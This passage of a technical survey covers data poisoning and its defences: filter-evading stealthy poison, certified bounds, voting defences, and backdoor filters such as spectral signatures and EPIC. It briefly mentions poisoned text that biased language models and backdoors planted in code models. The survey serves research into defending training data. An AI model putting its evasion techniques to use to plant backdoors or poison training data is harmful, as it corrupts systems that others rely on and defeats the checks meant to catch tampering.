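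An attacker could also be wrong about how the defender trains the model. In tests on the Enron dataset, the attacks stayed effective against four of the five filters when the defender made a single quick pass over the data or used a different loss function. The fifth, the training-loss filter, reduced the damage significantly. But this protection depended on the attacker's mistake, and Koh and colleagues note that a cautious attacker could leave a wider margin for error.

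Knowing the defence seems to matter less. The attacker in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* doesn't know the defence, but can make the poison harder to detect by accepting less damage. One of the defences tested, TRIM, repeatedly retrains a model on the examples that the model fits best. In an artificial example, TRIM easily removed poison designed purely for damage. When the attacker limited how extreme the poison could be, TRIM discarded several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones, and the resulting model was worse than one trained without any defence. On real data such as loan interest rates and house prices, most of the defences also did more harm than good against the stealthiest attacks.

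Making the poisoned points stealthy also made each one less damaging, though, so the attacker needed more of them. The same paper proposes a filter, BayesClean, that evaluates each point against the model's uncertainty about its prediction. It improved on the older filters when the poisoned points were stealthy and numerous. So even stealthy poison left some trace, which the older filters missed because they measured the wrong property.

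### From linear models to neural networks

Koh and colleagues assume in all their attacks that training finds the single best set of parameters. This is reasonable for linear classifiers but not for neural networks, where the result depends partly on random choices during training. They left open whether their attacks would work on neural networks.

Harmful training examples mostly do not have to look unusual. Lu and colleagues adapted the min-max attack to small neural networks trained on handwritten digits. With 3% poison, it lowered accuracy by 0.22 points for a simple network and 0.06 for a convolutional one, a type designed for images. Their own attack did more damage but was still weak, lowering accuracy by 1.50 and 1.11 points. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, their attack lowered accuracy by 4.29 points for a convolutional network and 5.54 for ResNet-18, a deeper network.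 They also found that a fixed percentage of poison did less damage in larger training sets.

This could mean that the attacks were poor or that the goal was out of reach. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found evidence for both. In training, each example pushes the parameters in the direction that would reduce its own loss, and training settles where the pushes cancel out. To make it settle on a chosen bad model, the poison has to balance the push from the clean data:

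$$(1-\lambda)\,g(\text{clean})+\lambda\,g(\text{poison})=0,$$

where $g$ is the average gradient, which measures the push, and $\lambda$ is the share of poison in the mixture. For logistic regression there is a limit to how hard any example can push in the direction that matters, about 0.28 on the scale used in the paper, however extreme the example is. If the clean data resist a bad model with a force of 0.014, the attacker needs at least $0.014/0.28=5\%$ as many poisoned examples as clean ones. Below that threshold no poison can produce that model, whether it looks normal or not.

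Each target has its own threshold, and an attacker may choose a different target. The threshold is zero for some targets if inputs can take any value, and ordinary least-squares regression has no threshold. A filter that bounds the inputs is therefore even more important. The result also adds a caveat to the theorem that two distinct examples are enough, because the attacker may need a great many copies of them.

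The 2023 paper also compared poisoning with direct tampering, in which an attacker overwrites the parameters of a trained model. Tampering lowered the simple digit network's accuracy by 20 points, while poison that changed the parameters by a similar amount lowered it by 1.5. So harmful models existed close to the clean one, but training on the poisoned data had not produced them. A new attack based on the balance condition did significantly more damage than earlier ones, which suggests that part of the apparent resistance to poisoning was due to weak attacks.

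*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reports the most damaging result for neural networks. Researchers already knew that a participant in shared training who can send arbitrary gradients can ruin a network. Bouaziz and colleagues used a technique called gradient inversion to search for images whose gradients imitate malicious gradients. With 1% poison, training collapsed in three of four runs on CIFAR-10, leaving a convolutional network no better than random guessing.

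The attacker in this experiment is unusually powerful. They see the network's parameters at every step of training and add new poison each time, whereas an ordinary poisoner posts data only once. Bouaziz and colleagues call the scenario impractical for now. The collapse also depended on the training method. With Adam, a widely used method that rescales gradients, 1% poison lowered the best validation accuracy from 67.1% to about 66.4%, and 20% poison lowered it to between 61% and 63%. Keeping the best version of the network from earlier in training also limited the damage.

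The only filter tested, Multi-Krum, was applied to gradients rather than to the images. It keeps the gradients that lie closest to one another and discards the rest. When 5% of the data were poisoned, it rejected almost all the poison from a crude attack that tried to reverse the direction of learning. A subtler attack shifted the average gradient by an amount comparable to the natural spread among clean examples, and 91% of its poison got through. Accuracy fell drastically, even though Multi-Krum was set to tolerate 10% poison. This result shows that the weakness of the coarse filters also occurs in a neural network. Overall, Multi-Krum still made training more robust.

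### What a person would notice

Koh and colleagues leave out human inspection because they are interested in data sets too large for people to check. A person would probably catch some of their poisoned examples. Their classifier represents an e-mail as a list of word counts, and a poisoned list may not correspond to any grammatical sentence. The poisoned examples may also carry labels that a person would not give them. Someone could read all 4,137 of Enron's training e-mails, but not a large web crawl.

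The poison that Lu and colleagues made for neural networks in 2022 is harder to spot because the images keep their correct labels and look very similar to ordinary ones. Automatic filters also did little against it. Discarding the 3% of examples with the highest loss reduced the damage to the simple digit network from 1.50 points to 1.49. Sever, a filter that looks for outliers among the gradients, reduced it to 1.32. Sever removed about a quarter of the damage to logistic regression, for which the poisoned images were visibly distorted.

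The poison that looked clean did modest harm, while Bouaziz and colleagues caused a collapse with images that only had to have valid pixel values. When they required each poisoned image to stay close to a real one, the attack became less effective. The regression experiments show a similar trade-off between damage and stealth. But stealth does not always reduce damage. Lu and colleagues found that their attack weakened when they left out the step that made the poison resemble clean images. According to the survey *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), one stealthier indiscriminate attack applies only where the attacker controls the entire training set.

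A targeted attack may need to change only one of a model's answers, so its poisoned examples need not look as unusual as those in an indiscriminate attack, which requires a large change to the model. Koh and colleagues cite a targeted attack that used about 50 poisoned examples to cause an error on a single test input. The poisoned text that made language models favour a chosen target also had a narrow aim, and Draganov and colleagues report that it kept its effect even after another model had paraphrased every example.

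## When filtering provably limits the damage

Koh and colleagues' attacks give a lower bound on the harm poison can do after filtering, but a defender deciding whether to rely on a filter needs an upper bound. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang derived one for linear classifiers from the filter's feasible set.

### An upper bound from the feasible set

The bound is simplest for a fixed filter, which accepts the same set of points whatever the attacker adds. Examples are a text filter that accepts only documents written in an approved vocabulary and an "oracle" filter that measures distances from the true class centres. No real defender knows the true centres, but an attack that succeeds against the oracle will probably also succeed against filters that have to estimate the centres. Practical filters are data-dependent, so the attacker can move the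 centres they estimate.

Suppose there are $n$ clean examples and the attacker adds $\epsilon n$ more, all from a fixed feasible set $\mathcal{F}$.

1. With enough data and some regularisation, the trained model's loss on new inputs is close to its average loss on the clean training examples.
2. Losses are never negative, so adding the poison's loss to the clean total can only increase it.
3. Training picks the model with the smallest combined total, so any other model $\theta$ has a total at least as large. Under $\theta$, each poisoned example contributes at most the highest loss in the feasible set.

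Therefore, for every $\theta$,

$$\text{test loss}\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)\;+\;\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\ell(\theta;x,y),$$

and the defender can use whichever $\theta$ makes the right-hand side smallest. Suppose some classifier has an average loss of 0.04 on the clean data, and no feasible example has a loss above 0.1 under it. With 30% poison, the loss after training is at most about $0.04+0.3\times0.1=0.07$. A support vector machine's loss is at least 1 on every mistake, so its error is at most about 7%.

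To find a good $\theta$, Steinhardt and colleagues alternate between finding the feasible example with the highest loss and adjusting the model towards it. This calculation gives both a bound on the damage and a candidate attack, made up of the examples found along the way. On large data sets, the loss this attack causes nearly matches the bound.

The bound is approximate because it assumes that training and test losses are close and that the clean examples the filter discards have little effect on the model. It also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. Calculating the bound requires the clean data, so a defender can use it to choose a filter in advance but not to certify a model trained on data of unknown quality.

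The experiments combined the centre-distance and slab filters. A dash means that no certified error is given.

| Data set | Class centres | Poison | Certified error | Error under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | True | 30% | 7% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | True | 30% | 10% | at most 4% |
| IMDB | True | 3% | – | 23% (12% when clean) |
| MNIST-1-7 | Estimated | 30% | – | 40% |
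| Dogfish | Estimated | 30% | – | 22% |

When the filter used the true class centres, the two image datasets withstood ten times the amount of poison that caused serious harm on IMDB. The IMDB film reviews have 89,527 word features, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative. These irrelevant features enlarge the feasible set, the set of points that pass the filter, without moving the classes further apart.

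With 30% poison, estimating the class centres from the poisoned data removed most of the protection. The attack moved one class's centre away from its true position, which rotated the slab and let the attacker place poison far on the wrong side of the other class. But with up to 5% poison, the worst-case loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12, which limits the error to about 12%.

### Which data sets resist poisoning

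Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, looked for the properties that make some data sets so much harder to poison than others. A linear classifier gives each input a score $w^\top x$ and compares it with a threshold, so only movement along the direction $w$ affects its answer. They therefore measure three quantities along $w$, the direction learned from clean data:

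$$\text{Sep}_w=\left|\mathbb{E}[w^\top x\mid +]-\mathbb{E}[w^\top x\mid -]\right|,\qquad \text{SD}_w=\sqrt{p_+\text{Var}[w^\top x\mid +]+p_-\text{Var}[w^\top x\mid -]},$$

$$\text{Size}_w(\mathcal{C})=\max_{\mathcal{C}}w^\top x-\min_{\mathcal{C}}w^\top x.$$

Separability is the gap between the classes' average scores. The standard deviation measures the spread within the classes, weighted by their shares $p_+$ and $p_-$ of the data. The size is the range of scores across $\mathcal{C}$, the set of all examples the attacker can add. Without a filter, $\mathcal{C}$ is limited only by the data format, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, and a filter shrinks it further.

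Suya and colleagues prove that for a support vector machine the error after poisoning is at most the clean loss plus $\epsilon(1+\text{Size}_w)$. This follows from the earlier bound if $\theta$ is the classifier trained on clean data. With a clean loss of 0.03 and 3% poison, the bound is 12% for a size of 2 but a nearly useless 66% for a size of 20. Well-separated classes with little spread lower the bound by keeping the clean loss low.

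The best possible attack is known exactly for data with a single feature. The two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with centres $\gamma_1<\gamma_2$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier consists of a threshold and a choice of which side to call positive. The attacker may add values between $-u$ and $u$ with either label. The best attack adds only the values $-u$, labelled positive, and $u$, labelled negative.

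If this poison is extreme enough, it reverses the classifier, which then calls the lower class positive. Otherwise it only shifts the threshold. For centres at $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, the classifier reverses when

$$L_{\text{correct}}+\epsilon(1+u)\;\ge\;L_{\text{reversed}},$$

where the two $L$ terms are the losses of the correct and the reversed classifier on clean data. The reversed classifier fits the poison perfectly and the correct one does not, so with enough extreme poison the reversed classifier has the lower total. For $\sigma=1$ and 3% poison, the formulas give these results.

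| Class centres | Clean error | Error after a threshold shift | $u$ needed for reversal | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and 3 | 0.13% | 0.32% | 132 | 99.9% |
| −1 and 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 53 | 84.1% |

In both cases, a filter that discards every value beyond 10 prevents the reversal and limits the attacker to a shift that adds less than 0.2 points of error. The analysis fixes the size of $w$ for simplicity. In simulations where $w$ could take any value, the damage rose gradually with $u$ instead of jumping.

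For real data, Suya and colleagues ran the strongest known attacks on support vector machines with 3% poison and no defence.

| Data set | Clean error | Added error (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
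| Enron without borderline e-mails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The added error is under 4 points for the first two digit pairs and over 30 for the e-mails. The last row shows that a low clean error does not indicate safety from poisoning. Removing the 3% of e-mails nearest the decision boundary made the clean task almost trivial but left it just as easy to poison.

The added error for Dogfish is harder to determine, and is close to 9 points according to other figures in the paper. The attacker could see the test images, and the poison raised the error to 31.8% on those but to only 6.5% on the clean training images. Suya and colleagues considered both errors because the test error alone would exaggerate the harm to images the attacker had never seen.

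These are correlations across a handful of data sets, but one experiment gives stronger evidence of cause. Suya and colleagues let the attacker use pixel values up to 10 instead of 1 on MNIST 1–7, leaving the clean images unchanged. The added error rose from 2.4 to 15.6 points. No real image has such pixels, but the result shows how much the damage depends on the limits placed on the attacker.

The measures don't carry over well between types of model. By these measures, CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network should be safer than handwritten digits with a small convolutional network, but the strongest attack added 13.7 points of error on CIFAR-10 and 9.6 on the digits.

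### What a filter adds

If a large feasible set makes data vulnerable, a filter should help by shrinking that set. Suya and colleagues tested the combined centre-distance and slab filter on three data sets. They used 10% poison for the digits because 3% did so little harm.

| Data set | Poison | Added error, no filter | Added error, filter | Clean error, no filter | Clean error, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
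| MNIST 1–7 | 10% | 7.7 | 1.0 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Dogfish | 3% | 8.7 | 4.3 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Enron | 3% | 31.9 | 25.6 | 2.9% | 3.2% |

The filter removed most of the damage on the digits, half on Dogfish and a fifth on Enron. It also doubled the clean error on the digits, so a defender who is never attacked would be worse off with it, but the total error under attack fell from 8.9% to 3.4%.

Enron needed filtering most, but the filter helped less there than on any other data set and left most of the damage in place. It did raise Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11, a larger improvement than on either image set. Sep/SD, however, stayed at 1.18, because discarding extreme examples doesn't move the two kinds of e-mail further apart.

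Better features may limit damage that a filter cannot. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell ships from trucks, using features from neural networks of increasing quality. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the added error fell, with a correlation of −0.98 between the added error and each ratio. This approach requires an unpoisoned feature extractor.

### Filtering by excess variance

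A distance filter has to accept everything within a radius that grows with the number of features. Methods from robust statistics avoid this problem by measuring the data's spread in every direction. In 2016, Diakonikolas and colleagues developed such filters for estimating averages, and they later extended the approach to model training in Sever.

The earlier example with 100 features shows why spread helps detect poison. Poison that is 10 above average on a single feature gets past a distance filter, but adding 3% of it raises that feature's variance from 1 to about 3.8. The alternative poison, 1 above average on every feature, leaves each feature's variance close to 1. But if the features vary independently, it raises the variance of their sum to about 3.8 times its clean value.

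In general, let $\lambda$ be the share of poison in the mixture and $a$ its average displacement from the clean centre in some direction. The overall average moves by $m=\lambda a$, and the displacement contributes

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)a^2=\frac{(1-\lambda)\,m^2}{\lambda}$$

to the variance in that direction. When $\lambda$ is small, the attacker can't move the average far without adding a great deal of variance. The filter uses this as follows.

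1. Find the direction in which the data have the most variance.
2. If the variance is close to what clean data should have, stop.
3. Otherwise, discard the examples that lie furthest from the average in that direction, and start again.

Suppose the clean variance is 1 in every direction and the filter stops once no direction has a variance above 2. If we ignore any clean examples the filter removes, 3% poison can then move the average by at most about 0.18, regardless of the number of features. With 10,000 features, the distance filter would allow a shift of 2.9.

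The guarantee depends on the defender knowing roughly how much the clean data vary. Suppose 3% of the clean examples belong to a legitimate group that is 10 above average on one feature. The clean variance of that feature is nearly 4. A defender who expects a variance of 1 will delete the group, but allowing for 4 can let poison through. Small samples cause a similar problem because, with fewer examples than features, some directions have a large variance by chance.

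Sever applies the same calculation to gradients instead of features. Training converges where the average gradient is zero, so limiting how far poison can shift that average also limits how far it can move the model, at least when the loss is well behaved. The guarantee holds for certain distributions of clean data, as Wang, Levine and Feizi note in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022). *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that theoretical work of this kind seeks good behaviour in the limit of large samples rather than error figures for particular data sets.

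Outside those conditions, filtering can work poorly, as Sever did on the small digit-recognition network that Lu and colleagues poisoned. Spectral signatures, a filter against backdoors, checks for excess variance in a neural network's internal features.

### Dense clusters and exact search

Another guarantee requires the clean data to be densely packed. Ding, Yang and Huang (2020), in *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks*, analysed DBSCAN, a clustering method that links points with many close neighbours and treats isolated points as outliers. The defender runs it on each class and keeps only the largest cluster. Ding and colleagues proved that this cluster contains all the clean examples and none of the poison if the clean data fill a connected region densely enough and every poisoned point lies more than some distance $\delta$ outside it.

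The number of clean examples this takes depends on the data's intrinsic dimension $\rho$, roughly the number of independent ways in which examples vary. Photographs with thousands of pixels may have a much lower intrinsic dimension. The required number grows at least as fast as $(\Delta/\delta)^\rho$, where $\Delta$ is the width of the clean region and $\delta$ is the gap. If the region is ten times as wide as the gap, this is on the order of 100 examples for $\rho=2$ but 10 billion for $\rho=10$.

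Ding and colleagues consider the bound too cautious, since a defence can work without removing every poisoned point. On artificial data, DBSCAN identified poison from the min-max attack better than the centre-distance and slab filters did, and its accuracy fell less as the amount of poison grew. Most of the defences they tested became much less accurate as the data's intrinsic dimension rose.

The required gap is a more serious restriction. The assumption is reasonable when the classes are far apart, because an example with a flipped label then lies well outside the region of its new class. But the assumption excludes poison that is close to clean examples of the same class, such as subtly altered images with correct labels.

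If $z$ of $n$ examples are poisoned, a defender could try to avoid assumptions about the data by searching directly for the $n-z$ examples that a support vector machine can separate with the widest margin. With 100 examples, 3 of them poisoned, there are 161,700 subsets to try, and the number grows rapidly with the size of the dataset.

Ding and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete even in its simplest form, where the classifier has to separate one class from a single point. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. They also ruled out a scheme that gets arbitrarily close to the best margin with only a polynomial increase in time. These results concern the hardest cases, in which the number of dimensions grows with the problem. Quick approximate methods may still do well on ordinary data, but they don't guarantee finding the best subset.

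### Errors that no defence can rule out

Even a learner with unlimited computing power could not avoid all the damage. Learning theorists study this with the malicious noise model, in which each training example has a probability $\lambda$ of being one the attacker chose freely. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) presents Kearns and Li's classic result that no learner can guarantee an error below $e$ once $\lambda$ reaches $e/(1+e)$.

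The proof uses two rules for spotting spam that the learner can't tell apart from the training data. They agree on everything except one message, which is spam under one rule and legitimate under the other, and which makes up a share $p$ of clean mail. Clean copies of this message make up $(1-\lambda)p$ of the training data, and the attacker fills the share $\lambda$ it controls with copies that have the opposite label. If $\lambda=(1-\lambda)p$, half the copies carry each label whichever rule is true. Whichever rule the learner picks, it will be wrong on a share $p=\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ of clean mail if the other rule is true.

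This fraction is the ratio of poison to clean data, so adding 3% poison can force a 3% error. A learner can halve the expected error by tossing a coin on the disputed message. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gave the first reasonably efficient algorithm that achieves this halved error in general. The algorithm relies on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest training mistakes, which can be hard to compute. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) rearranges the halved bound to state the noise limit as $2e/(1+2e)$ for an error of $e$.

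The certified 7% error on MNIST-1-7 with 30% poison is consistent with this limit. The theorem applies to learners that must work for every data distribution, whereas the certificate applies to one easy data set and a filter that knows the true class centres.

With 3% poison, the error on Enron is 28.8% even after filtering, far above the limit. Much of this gap may come from the learning method. Given enough data, choosing the rule with the fewest training mistakes achieves the $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ limit without any filter. A support vector machine minimises a different loss, under which one extreme example can count as much as many ordinary mistakes. Enron also has more distinct words (5,166) than training e-mails (4,137), so it probably doesn't have enough data for the theory to apply.

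Blanc also considers an attacker who can replace a share $\lambda$ of the clean examples after seeing them all. The best guaranteed error is $2\lambda$ for a learner that makes deterministic predictions and $1.5\lambda$ for one that can randomise them. It falls to $\lambda$ if the randomising learner also knows the distribution of clean inputs or has a large enough sample of trusted, unlabelled inputs.

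### The lethal dose conjecture

The malicious-noise limit is the same for all learning tasks, but some tasks need far more data than others. Wang and colleagues conjecture that these tasks are also easier to poison. Under their conjecture, if even the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$. For a task that needs 500 clean examples, a training set of 50,000 could withstand on the order of 100 poisoned ones.

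Suppose again that the true distribution could be either of two, which differ by a small amount $\delta$. A learner needs on the order of $1/\delta$ clean examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make data from one look like data from the other by changing about $\delta N$ of the $N$ examples, so the attacker needs fewer changes when the distributions are harder to tell apart.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three idealised tasks. In the easiest, the inputs form $k$ perfect clusters and the learner only has to learn each cluster's label. This takes on the order of $k$ clean examples, and an attacker who changes roughly one in $k$ examples can defeat any defence. The other two tasks are memorising unrelated inputs and classifying normally distributed data.

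The conjecture assumes an attacker who can delete examples as well as add them, and it applies to one test input at a time. Suya and colleagues argue that it is therefore too pessimistic about indiscriminate attacks that only add data, since the same poison has to cause errors on many inputs at once. They also point out that $n$ is usually unknown and that the constant factor can matter a lot in practice.

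### Voting without detection

If the conjecture is right, Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, even though it doesn't identify poison. It uses a fixed rule to assign each training example to one of $k$ groups. The defender trains a separate model on each group and combines their predictions by vote. Adding or deleting an example affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote.

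Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, with 150 choosing "cat", 59 choosing "dog" and the rest choosing other labels. "Cat" leads by 91 votes, and each changed vote can reduce that lead by at most 2, so the answer stays "cat" after any 45 additions or deletions of training examples. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting one and adding another.

The certificate makes no assumption about what the poison looks like, so it covers even clean-label attacks, and the base models can be neural networks. The defender can compute it from the votes of models trained on possibly poisoned data, whereas the feasible-set bound requires the clean data. It guarantees only that poison within the budget did not change the prediction, which may still be wrong.

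The certificate covers only a small amount of poisoning. An attacker who controls half of the $k$ groups can overturn even a unanimous vote, so the certificate can never cover more than about $k/2$ changes. Suya and colleagues report that with 500 groups on CIFAR-10, the share of test images with a certified correct answer falls to zero at 250 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the training set. They also report that with Finite Aggregation, a refined version of the method, and 1,200 groups, the share for handwritten digits falls to zero at 600 poisoned examples, or 1%.

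More groups allow a larger budget but leave each model with less data. With 500 groups, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 100 images, or ten per class, instead of 50,000. The models become less accurate and their votes scatter, which shrinks the winning label's lead. The practical limit on $k$ therefore depends on how well the models learn from little data.

Wang and colleagues raised that limit with stronger data augmentation, which trains each model on varied copies of its images. On CIFAR-10, the models needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy, so the defender could use twice as many groups. The certified budget roughly doubled without a loss of accuracy, and on a traffic-sign dataset it more than tripled.

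The certificates may also greatly understate how robust models are to indiscriminate attacks. The CIFAR-10 certificate reaches zero at 0.5% poison. With 3% poison, the strongest attack that Suya and colleagues cite reduced the accuracy of a single network, trained on all the data without voting, from 95% to 81%. Much stronger attacks may exist, but Suya and colleagues think it unlikely that one could reduce accuracy to zero with only 0.5% poison.

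## Filters that read a neural network's internal features

Voting protects a neural network without identifying any poisoned examples, but only if they are a tiny share of the data. Against larger backdoor attacks, defenders usually try to find the poisoned examples, which is hard to do from pixel values. Photographs of one class vary widely in background, lighting and pose, while a trigger can be as small as one pixel, which accounts for three of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked for excess variance in the pixel values and found the trigger's signal too weak to detect.

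A trained network's internal features are more promising. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, and the late layers mostly represent whatever helps predict the label. In a poisoned training set, the trigger predicts its label very reliably, so training tends to amplify the trigger's effect on these features. Poisoned and clean images may then have very different features even if their pixels are similar, and a defender could separate them without knowing the trigger.

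### Spectral signatures

The filter that Tran and colleagues built on this idea needs an upper limit $\varepsilon$ on the share of poisoned examples in a class.

1. Train a network on the whole suspect data set.
2. For every example $x_i$ in a class, record the feature vector $R(x_i)$ from a late layer.
3. Compute the average vector $\hat R$ of the class and subtract it from each vector.
4. Find the direction $v$ in which the centred vectors vary most (the top right singular vector of the matrix that has them as rows).
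5. Score each example by its squared displacement in that direction, $\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
6. Discard the highest-scoring examples, up to a share of $1.5\,\varepsilon$, and repeat for the other classes.
7. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

Poison that lies far from the clean average adds variance in its own direction, as it does with the variance filters of robust statistics. If this added variance far exceeds the clean variance in every direction, $v$ points roughly towards the poison.

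Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which this works. Suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned vectors have a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, that their averages are $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$, and that $\varepsilon$ is the true share of poison. If

$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some threshold on the displacement along $v$ catches all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the poison and wrongly flags less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples. With 5% poison, the averages have to be about $11\sigma$ apart, and with 1% about $24\sigma$, so the guarantee is hardest to obtain when the attacker needs only a few examples. The proof doesn't show that training will produce such a gap.

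The filter usually worked in their experiments. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs in their main results, and in the worst run it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the attack success rate was never more than 0.8 percentage points higher than for a network trained on clean data. The filter also removed all the poison in eight runs out of eight when they merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class, whose varied content might have hidden the poison.

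These early attacks used wrong labels and did not try to evade the filter. Researchers have since used the method elsewhere, for example on models of program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

### Clusters, rescaled features and neighbours

Activation clustering, also from 2018, divides the feature vectors of each class into two clusters and treats a suspicious cluster, typically the smaller one, as poison. It assumes that the poison forms its own group. The direction of greatest variance, which spectral signatures relies on, may reflect an ordinary difference, such as between brown and white dogs. SPECTRE (2021) addresses this weakness by estimating how the clean features vary, using methods that tolerate some poison, and rescaling the features so that clean examples vary about equally in all directions. This should make the poison's extra variance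 easier to see. Deep k-NN (2020) discards examples whose label differs from those of their nearest neighbours in feature space, so it assumes that poison lies among examples of another class.

Khaddaj and colleagues compared three of these filters on CIFAR-10. The table shows how accurately the retrained networks classified images containing the trigger. A network without a backdoor would score about 86%.

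| Attack and share of poison | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5%, setup A | 19.9% | 19.7% | 20.2% | 31.0% |
| Wrong labels, 1.5%, setup B | 49.6% | 48.9% | 45.3% | 78.2% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | – | 13.3% |
| Clean-label, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 80.7% | 85.4% |
| Clean-label, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 51.2% | 85.6% |
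| Weaker clean-label, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 52.3% | 71.9% |

Activation clustering and SPECTRE made little difference in most of these tests, although SPECTRE had removed nearly all the BadNets poison in Pan and colleagues' tests. Spectral signatures did well against the stronger clean-label attacks but poorly in two of the three tests of attacks that used wrong labels, which the method was designed to stop. One likely reason is that there was too much poison to form a small group of outliers. If 5% of the whole training set moves into one class, it makes up about a third of that class.

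Results for the same attack can also conflict. The clean-label attack in the table is Label Consistent, which adds a trigger to correctly labelled images that are hard to classify. *UltraClean* (Zhao and Lao, 2023) tested spectral signatures on three versions of this attack. The filter found between 52% and 81% of the poisoned images, but the attack still succeeded at least about 98% of the time.

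*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images in most tests, even though the defender knew which class contained the poison and could flag 135 of its 800 images. The poisoned images' features were not clearly separated from those of clean ones.

### Gradients, noise and clean subsets

Other filters measure how an example behaves in training or how the network responds to it. EPIC, by Yang and colleagues, compares gradients. A targeted clean-label attack makes the gradients of the poisoned images imitate the gradient the target image would have under the wrong label. The poisoned images start out different from one another, and the attacker can change each one only slightly. Yang and colleagues found that the gradients of effective poisoned images therefore move away from the rest of their class early in training without resembling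 each other.

EPIC first trains the network for 10 to 30 passes over the data. It then picks representative examples from each class, totalling 10% to 30% of the data, and assigns every other example to the representative with the most similar gradient. EPIC treats a representative with no other examples assigned to it as isolated and drops it. It repeats the selection, assignment and removal every few passes.

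On CIFAR-10, EPIC's mildest setting reduced the success rate of a strong targeted attack from 45% to 2.3%, while accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5%. With spectral signatures and activation clustering, the attack succeeded 10% and 11% of the time, respectively. In a shorter training run, Deep k-NN reduced its success rate only from 25% to 21%. EPIC was less effective against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack, reducing its success rate from 78.5% to 11.6%.

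The obvious way to evade EPIC is to make the poison less isolated, as Koh and colleagues did when they clustered poison to evade a nearest-neighbour filter. Yang and colleagues argue that crafting poison with similar gradients throughout training would take too much computation and might weaken the attack, but they did not test this.

UltraClean, Zhao and Lao's own filter, measures how much an image's classification changes after denoising. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, makes two smoothed copies of each image by standard methods, and computes

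$$s=\lVert v-v_1\rVert_1+\lVert v-v_2\rVert_1,$$

where $v$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the network's class probabilities for the original and the two copies. If smoothing changes a two-class output from $(0.9,\,0.1)$ to $(0.3,\,0.7)$, that copy adds 1.2 to the score. The method assumes that a trigger acts as noise, which smoothing disturbs, and that small disturbances grow as they pass through the layers.

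UltraClean found 72% to 100% of the poison from the hidden-trigger attack that had defeated spectral signatures. But the share of poison found does not reliably predict whether the attack will fail. On CIFAR-10, discarding 20% of the data removed 94.7% of the Label Consistent poison, yet the attack still succeeded 52.9% of the time. Discarding 30% removed 97.4% of the poison and reduced the success rate to 1.6%. Against another backdoor, planted in a traffic-sign dataset, removing only 39.9% of the poison reduced the success rate from 51.5% to 1.9%, though the network's accuracy also fell from 95.5% to 88.5%. A defender who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to choose how much data to discard. When Zhao and Lao made the Label Consistent changes fainter to evade the filter, the attack succeeded between 22% and 48% of the time after filtering.

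Meta-Sift looks for examples that are almost certainly clean instead of trying to find all the poison. It assumes that a model trained only on clean data will have a high loss on poisoned examples. It therefore searches for a training subset that gives a model the highest possible loss on the remaining data. This subset could serve as the trusted data that detectors such as ASSET require.

### TraceGuard

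All the filters above except Meta-Sift compute their scores with a network trained on the suspect data, so the poison affects the network used to detect it. TraceGuard, Li and colleagues' filter for captioned images, instead uses CLIP, a public network that places images and texts in a common feature space. TraceGuard computes six measures of how each example relates to the rest of the data.

- **Neighbour support** (two measures) checks whether examples with similar images also have similar captions, and the reverse.
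- **Neighbour disagreement** compares the examples reached by going to similar images and then to similar captions with those reached in the opposite order.
- **Support gap** is the drop in similarity between an example and its neighbours when the comparison switches from images to captions, or from captions to images.
- **Phrase frequency** is the share of the data set that contains the example's most common phrase.
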